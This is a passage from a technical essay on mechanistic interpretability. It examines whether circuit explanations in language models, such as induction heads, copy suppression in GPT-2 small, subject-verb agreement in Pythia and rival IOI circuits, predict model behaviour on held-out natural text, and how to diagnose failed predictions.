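The third involves heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. They had caused trouble because their attention patterns differ from text to text, even though the result hardly changes. A first-layer head's only input is the tokens themselves, so attending to an earlier "urs" gives it the same information as attending to the current one. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched raised the score to 91%, but the account then included very little about them. The last version is more specific. It treats three of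 the heads as if they always attended to the current token, and it scored 86%. Redwood's summary gives 89% for the refined account, which matches neither result.

In outline, the refined account is still easy to understand. The head looks for an earlier place where the last few tokens were similar and copies what came next. But the test specifies only which tokens and heads the queries and keys may draw on, not what the model does with them, so "similar" is an interpretation. The researchers described their hypotheses as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to humans.

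They also used the scores to guide the refinements, so the 86%, unlike the 35%, is partly the result of fitting. A fair test of the refined account would need fresh text, preferably with a different list of tokens.

When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote the original paper on induction heads, they guessed the low score roughly correctly. They evidently knew that the simple account left a lot out, but a reader could not have learned this from the three steps.

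### From Negative Name Mover to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, help the model "hedge" against its own mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText and found that it has little to do with names in particular. Its main job has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
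2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

In IOI, the Name Movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Under the old label, the head should do little in text without names, but under the new account it should act wherever the model is about to repeat a word. McDougall and colleagues found that it suppressed "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine". They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. Of that sample, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression.

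#### Evidence from the weights

The model's weights are the same whatever text it reads, so they can be used to predict the head's behaviour without choosing any text. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits would fall most. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the". On OpenWebText, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time. The calculation from the weights was therefore a good predictor of the head's behaviour on real text.

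In a second calculation, the researchers found which token in the vocabulary would attract the most attention from the head when the model is about to predict a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when the researchers used the current token in place of the predicted one. This suggests that the head does respond to predictions and isn't simply matching similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them.

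#### Keeping only the claimed mechanism

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression, in two ways:

- For each token the head attends to, they kept only the portion of its output that lowers that token's own logit.
- They mean-ablated the contributions from all earlier tokens except the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point.

They measured how far the model's output moved, using KL divergence, and compared this with mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

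effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression left) / (average divergence with the head ablated)

On OpenWebText, the account explained 76.9% of the head's effect. It explained 81.1% with only the first restriction applied and 95.2% with only the second. With both applied, it explained the most, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where the head had the largest effect.

#### What remains unexplained

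The figure of 76.9% depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of head 10.7's effect as measured by the net change in the model's loss, but only 45% as measured by the size of the change on each prediction, regardless of direction. Surprisingly, the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, which the net figure does not show.

The baseline is also above zero, which makes the 76.9% less impressive than it looks. When the team applied its restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half of their effect, although none did as well as 10.7.

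The biggest gap for prediction is in the second step. The ablation restricts which tokens the head may use, but it takes the amount of attention from the real model. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention from the predicted words alone, the account explained only 25% of the effect. Including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting two adjustment factors for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61% on test data. They acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when the head suppresses copying, or how strongly. Someone with only the three steps could predict which word the head will suppress, but would often be wrong about by how much.

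The copy suppression account also doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' guess that the head's purpose is hedging. It describes an operation, which may or may not serve that purpose. Removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, and reducing overconfidence is one of the copy suppression paper's three theories of why such heads form.

In the wider account, the negative heads respond to the Name Movers' prediction, which also explains why they push less against the right answer once an experimenter removes the Name Movers. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the signal from the Name Movers with one from prompts with unrelated names. The negative heads then divided their attention almost equally between IO and S1. Slightly more of head 10.7's preference for IO came from unidentified information in the Name Movers' output than from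 the predicted name. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

Copy suppression may explain why the negative heads shifted so strongly towards the second "Mary" in the "Mary Park" test. If these heads attend to earlier copies of the word the model is about to predict, they would attend to both copies in that prompt. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test with place names that repeat S instead.

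### Subject-verb agreement on Wikipedia sentences

The best recent case of a circuit carrying over to natural text is the subject-verb agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. They collected 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. For each opening, they wrote by hand a version with the opposite grammatical number, such as "The origin of Imagism is" for "The origins of Imagism are". They changed past-tense verbs to the present and required every subject and verb to be a single token.

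They scored the circuit on necessity and sufficiency. For necessity, they mean-ablated the circuit and measured what share of the model's preference for the right verb form disappeared. For sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the opposite-number sentence and measured how far the preference moved towards the model's preference on that sentence.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
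|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (pattern used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The WikiText scores are only slightly below those on the original pattern. Sufficiency of 82% is enough to reverse the model's choice. The model initially favored the verb form used in the text by an average of 4.29 in log probability, but after the swap it favored the other form by about 2.3, or odds of roughly ten to one. The account predicts this kind of reversal because, in it, the circuit carries the subject's number to the verb.

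The sentences are less varied than "natural text" suggests. All 80 begin with "The" followed immediately by the subject, so the subject is in the same position as in the templates. They are also not all independent, since at least three are about antimony and two are about the bombing of or attacks on Ancona. One label is doubtful, because Yao and colleagues count "The method and timing of mowing is" as singular, where many readers would expect "are". They list every sentence, so readers can check them, but they don't give a rule for selecting them.

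The most serious omission is adverbs before the verb, which they had already found to be a weakness. When they added one, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42% and the swap no longer reversed the model's average preference. The other changes they tried, including extra adjectives and an opening phrase that moved the subject, left sufficiency between 81% and 88%. Adverbs are common in that position in ordinary English, and a random sample of Wikipedia sentences would have included some, but none of the 80 sentences has a word like "often" there. The good WikiText score therefore doesn't cover one of the most likely causes of failure.

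### Induction heads found on random tokens

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found induction heads on artificial data and then checked them on real text. The artificial data were 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing A B and ending with a second A. In OLMoE, an open model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time, four heads attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position. Ablating them cut the model's accuracy at predicting B from 4.8% to zero.

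Xu then ablated the same four heads on OpenWebText, at positions where the real next token had already appeared earlier in the passage. This reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads in the same layers, and lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. On the random tokens, ablating the four heads had reduced accuracy only 1.4 times as much as ablating random heads. For Pythia-410M, Xu reports an effect in the same direction on natural text but no ratio.

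These ratios depend heavily on which random heads serve as the comparison, and Xu generally used one random set per test. In a check on artificial data with larger sets, ablating each of eight further random sets gave OLMoE accuracies from 3.85% to 15.6%, compared with 4.8% for the intact model, so some random ablations improved accuracy. If the random effect is close to zero, dividing by it gives a large ratio that another draw might not reproduce.

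Xu concludes that the circuit found on random tokens is the one doing induction on real text. The result shows that the four heads matter there, but the filter also includes positions that don't involve induction. A word like "the" will nearly always have appeared earlier in a passage, whether or not the token before it also repeats. Unlike Redwood's filter, this one also selects positions by the correct next token, so it leaves out every case where the heads copy a token and are wrong. A sharper test would take positions where the next token appeared earlier in the passage and compare those where the current token also came just before it the first time with those where it didn't. If the induction account is right, ablating the four heads should impair prediction much more in the first set.

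## What a passed or failed prediction shows about the mechanism

An account can pass held-out tests and still be wrong about how the model works, or fail them and be mostly right. The clearest evidence that a wrong account can pass comes from small models whose performance on familiar data did not show which of two rules they had learned.

### Heads that forecast a rule without supporting it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal counts but broke the nesting rule, so a model that follows the equal-count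 rule accepts them all and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Sixty-six models accepted every test string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 classified each test string by its first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

The team then looked for heads whose attention separates positions where too many brackets have closed from all other positions. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They expected models with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected most of the test strings. But 32% of the models that rejected most of the test strings had no such head.

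A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The two rules gave the same result on the training data. In 59 models, an early head attended to the main auxiliary, and 76% of those models mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. Knowing about the head improves prediction only slightly, because the reported figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models mostly followed that rule. Predicting the main-clause rule for every model would be right 67% of the time, compared with 72% when using the head to predict the rule.

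For the bracket models, Li and colleagues also compared the heads with a baseline that uses only the model's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that penalises large weights), and no information about its internals. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor of the nesting rule | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
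| Presence of a qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The best predictor in the first column is a list of training settings, which does not explain how a model classifies brackets. Good prediction on held-out cases is therefore not enough for explanation. In the second column, the settings are useless for prediction, while the attention patterns still have some predictive value, although only six combinations of settings had enough variety to be scored.

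To find out what the heads do, Li and colleagues ablated the attention of every head by making each token attend equally to all earlier ones. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effects on the test strings were much larger, and correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on familiar strings. Ablating these models on familiar data alone would therefore have shown very little about what the same ablation does on other data.

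The direction of the effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less when their attention was flattened, as one would expect. Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the rest. Models with sign-matching heads also tended to follow the rule, but flattening their attention made them follow it more, so the heads had been suppressing it. Mean ablation and ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern.

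For this comparison, the team classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings, but the forecasts relied on their behaviour on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to the rule-breaking positions on the test strings instead. When the team classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. So the heads used for the forecasts mostly supported the rule, and the suppressors can be distinguished only with the test data.

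In the question-forming models, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so these heads carry some information about the rule but have no detectable role in applying it.

### Why causal features still predict better on average

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks: IOI, questions about whether a price falls within a range, factual recall, multiple-choice exam questions and an instruction-following task. They then changed prompt details that should not matter, such as the wording or the currency symbol, and tested which predictors still worked.

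Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a variable that the model is known to compute. In IOI, this is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method works as follows:

1. Find the part of the model's internal state that holds the variable, using familiar prompts.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record that part of its state.
3. Insert the recorded state into runs on several familiar prompts, leaving the rest of each run unchanged.
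4. Check whether each run now gives the answer that the variable implies. If the new prompt's answer is its second name, a run on a prompt about Alice and Bob should produce "Bob".
5. Use the success rate as the predicted chance that the model answers the new prompt correctly.

The result should work in any prompt if the model has computed the variable properly, but it probably won't if unfamiliar wording has disrupted the computation.

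Value probing takes less computation. It trains a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value ("first" or "second") from the same part of the state. If the classifier is confident about a new prompt, the method predicts that the network will answer correctly. If the state lies between the two values, or far from both, the method predicts an error.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests with changed inputs, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the names in the IOI task came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation still separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own confidence scored 0.767, and value probing scored 0.611.

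The 13.84% compares whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing causal features. A fairer comparison uses the ten tests in which Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on different parts of the state. The average score was 0.78 for parts that hold a causal variable and 0.68 for background parts, but the background parts did better in three tests, including IOI with rephrased templates (0.749 against 0.665). Some early-layer features had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

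These findings are compatible with the bracket experiments. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role predict better on average, while Li and colleagues found that some features without a supporting role can also predict. Li and colleagues predicted which of many models follow a rule, and a by-product of training can help with that if the same training conditions produce both the by-product and the rule. They compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with differences in how people respond to painkillers but doesn't cause them. Huang and colleagues instead predicted which of a single model's answers are right. Those answers all come from the same training, so a by-product of it is less likely to help.

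### Instrumentalists and realists

Li and colleagues call their goal instrumentalist. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists think theories are tools for predicting observations, and that a useful concept need not correspond to anything real. Realists think a good theory describes things that exist and have effects. An instrumentalist can accept the claim "this model represents nesting" because it predicts the model's behaviour, while a realist also wants to know whether a representation of nesting produces that behaviour.

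The best argument for instrumentalism is that causal tests often fail to identify the single true mechanism that realists want. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against an XOR network and found that both matched it perfectly under every intervention, each in several different parts of the network. Interventions can also disturb what they are supposed to measure. Li and colleagues cite gene editing, which can trigger a tumour-suppressing gene, so the surviving cells are disproportionately ones in which that gene's response is defective. Self-repair causes a similar problem in language models.

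Realists can reply that explanations are also used to decide how to change a model. Suppose an engineer wants a bracket model to follow the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads usually follow it, so the engineer strengthens those heads. The ablation results suggest that this would make the model less likely to follow the rule. By-products also stop being informative when the conditions that produced them change, as the training settings did in the table above.

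A more general argument for realism, associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. This argument is weak for the bracket heads, because a shared cause is enough to explain why they predict the rule. It is stronger for an account that correctly predicts many different things, including the effects of interventions.

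Realists and instrumentalists disagree less once the tests include interventions. The results of interventions are observations too, and an instrumentalist who wants to predict them needs to know which parts of the network produce the behavior. The two positions still differ when two conflicting accounts agree about every input and every intervention. A realist would say that at most one of the accounts is true, but no experiment could show which, and anyone using them to monitor or repair a model could pick either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could reasonably accept explanations that support prediction and control without requiring them to be unique. I think that is a good standard for using circuit accounts, but that it gives no reason to describe one surviving account as the mechanism.

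### When prediction can separate rival circuits

Rival explanations also occur outside toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits, penalizing the reuse of connections from earlier searches. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, gave the right name the higher score on every test prompt when everything else was set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

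Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for IOI, all present during normal operation. Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches return different circuits, but they interpret these circuits as different samples of one mechanism. A list of connections isn't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

Part of the variety arises because a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one to count as successful. A circuit that always does this can't reproduce any of the model's errors. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match the model's full output distribution, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 34% of their connections, up from 6% when only the answer counted. The circuits in *Certified Circuits* (2026) classified 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 78% for the full image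 model, so despite their higher accuracy they must have disagreed with the model on at least 17% of the photographs.

The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. The circuit produced the right name on 86.7% of prompts. This is surprising because head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which, according to the original account, make the right answer less likely.

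Copy suppression is a likely explanation. Because nothing reaches its queries and keys, head 10.7 should attend equally to every token and lower a name's logit once for each time the name occurs. This produces the counting rule, which favours "Mary" because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If this is correct, the tiny circuit should choose "John" when "Mary" occurs three times, whereas GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" on average. Testing such prompts would then reveal a failure that does not appear on the templates.

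New inputs can distinguish between two proposed circuits only if the circuits give different outputs on them. If the circuits compute the same function with different parts, a researcher has to intervene on the full model. Removing the connections found only in circuit A should damage the behaviour if the model relies on A, and have little effect if it relies on B. If removing either circuit's unique connections has little effect but removing both sets damages the behaviour, the model probably has two routes. Combined removals mattered even for the three-connection circuit, where removing any one connection from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

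Different circuits sometimes implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between runs on rare and common words and found them interchangeable, which suggests that the circuits for the two kinds of words were doing the same job. Their transfer test could still have missed small differences. It was likely to detect a circuit's advantage on its own kind of words only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected part, instead of only the connections in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

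### A visual illusion for a language model

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation if it would probably have failed had the explanation been false. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made such a prediction in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To place a line break correctly, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one.

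The team found that, on other kinds of text, these heads sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. This marker appears in git diffs, which list changes to code, and there it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. The team reasoned that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, might disrupt the count.

As predicted, inserting "@@" disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. The counting heads also attended to the "@@", as expected. To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, the team tested 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code or used as separators, and strings that drew more attention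 from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive. The insertion also misled the model when the prompt explicitly asked it to compare the lengths of two lines.

Probably no one would have thought of "@@" without looking at the heads, which makes this test stronger than the one with the extra sentence about Mary. But the prediction gave only the direction of the effect, not its size, and code symbols may also make a line break less likely by leading the model to treat the passage as code, where fixed-width line breaks are less common. To test this, one could leave "@@" in the text but restore the heads' normal attention. If the line break becomes likely again, the heads are responsible. The explicit comparison is already some evidence against the code explanation, since that task doesn't involve predicting a line break.

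### Diagnosing a failed prediction

A true account of one part of a network can still lead to a wrong prediction if another part has more influence. But there is little reason to believe an account that makes no successful predictions. After a failure, it is useful to establish which part of the test or the account was at fault.

Before looking for a cause, the researcher should repeat the test on new prompts to rule out chance. The table then starts with the check that takes the least work.

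| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Two people who haven't seen the results derive predictions from the account separately | They disagree about the inputs that failed |
| Bad ablation | Compare with the intact model, then use other replacement values | The failure disappears or changes direction |
| Account too narrow | Check each part's stated role on the failed inputs, then restore omitted parts | The roles hold, and the restored parts correct the prediction better than random ones do |
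| Model switches mechanism | Find a second circuit on the failed inputs and test both circuits on both sets | Each circuit works on its own inputs and fails on the other's |
| Wrong account | Test each stated step with interventions on the original inputs | A step fails even there |

If two readers derive different predictions from the same account, its wording is ambiguous, and it needs a more exact rule and a test on new inputs. If they derive the same prediction and it is wrong, ambiguous wording did not cause the error.

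A **bad ablation** can explain a failed prediction only if the test involved an ablation. If predictions improve after switching to other replacement values, the researcher should still compare the improvement with a control. Zhang and colleagues tried averages taken from prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and their IOI circuits reproduced more of the model's errors, but adding a fixed amount to the logit of S reproduced at least as many. When an ablation unexpectedly has no effect, the researcher should also repeat it on inputs that don't follow the template, because flattening the bracket models' attention had little effect until the strings changed.

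A prediction can fail because the account is too narrow. The parts in the account still do their jobs, but something it leaves out changes the result. This happened with the missed errors in IOI, where restoring omitted heads recovered most of them. If a prediction fails on only one kind of input and the researcher can't find an omitted part, they can narrow the account's stated scope, but should then test the revised account on new inputs within that scope.

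When a network switches mechanisms, the original parts stop doing their stated jobs on the failed inputs, and other parts take over. Rai and colleagues consider transfer that fails in both directions the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap.

If the researcher doesn't know which inputs belong together, Rai and colleagues' method can suggest groups. It scores how much each connection contributes on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proof of separate mechanisms. A single circuit found from pooled prompts can hide a switch between mechanisms, as it did for the mixture of addition and box questions.

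An account of a circuit may contain a false step that goes unnoticed on the original inputs because nobody has tested it directly. Suppose an account describes the Duplicate Token heads as detectors of male names. Changing the repeated name from "John" to "Alice" in an original template would be enough to refute it. Causal scrubbing can reveal less obvious mistakes.

A failed prediction can have more than one cause, as the IOI prompts with a second "Mary" show. The account's wording is ambiguous, but choosing one of the three rules would not have made the account correct, because each led to at least one wrong prediction. Ablation can't explain those failures, because they concern the intact model, not the subgraph that S2 Hacking affected.

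The "Mary Park" results point to two further causes: the step that removes every repeated name is wrong, and the account omits whatever makes the model treat the two repetitions differently. To check whether the model also switches mechanisms between prompt types, a researcher could find a circuit on prompts with a second "Mary" and test it on ordinary IOI prompts, then test the original circuit on the prompts with a second "Mary".
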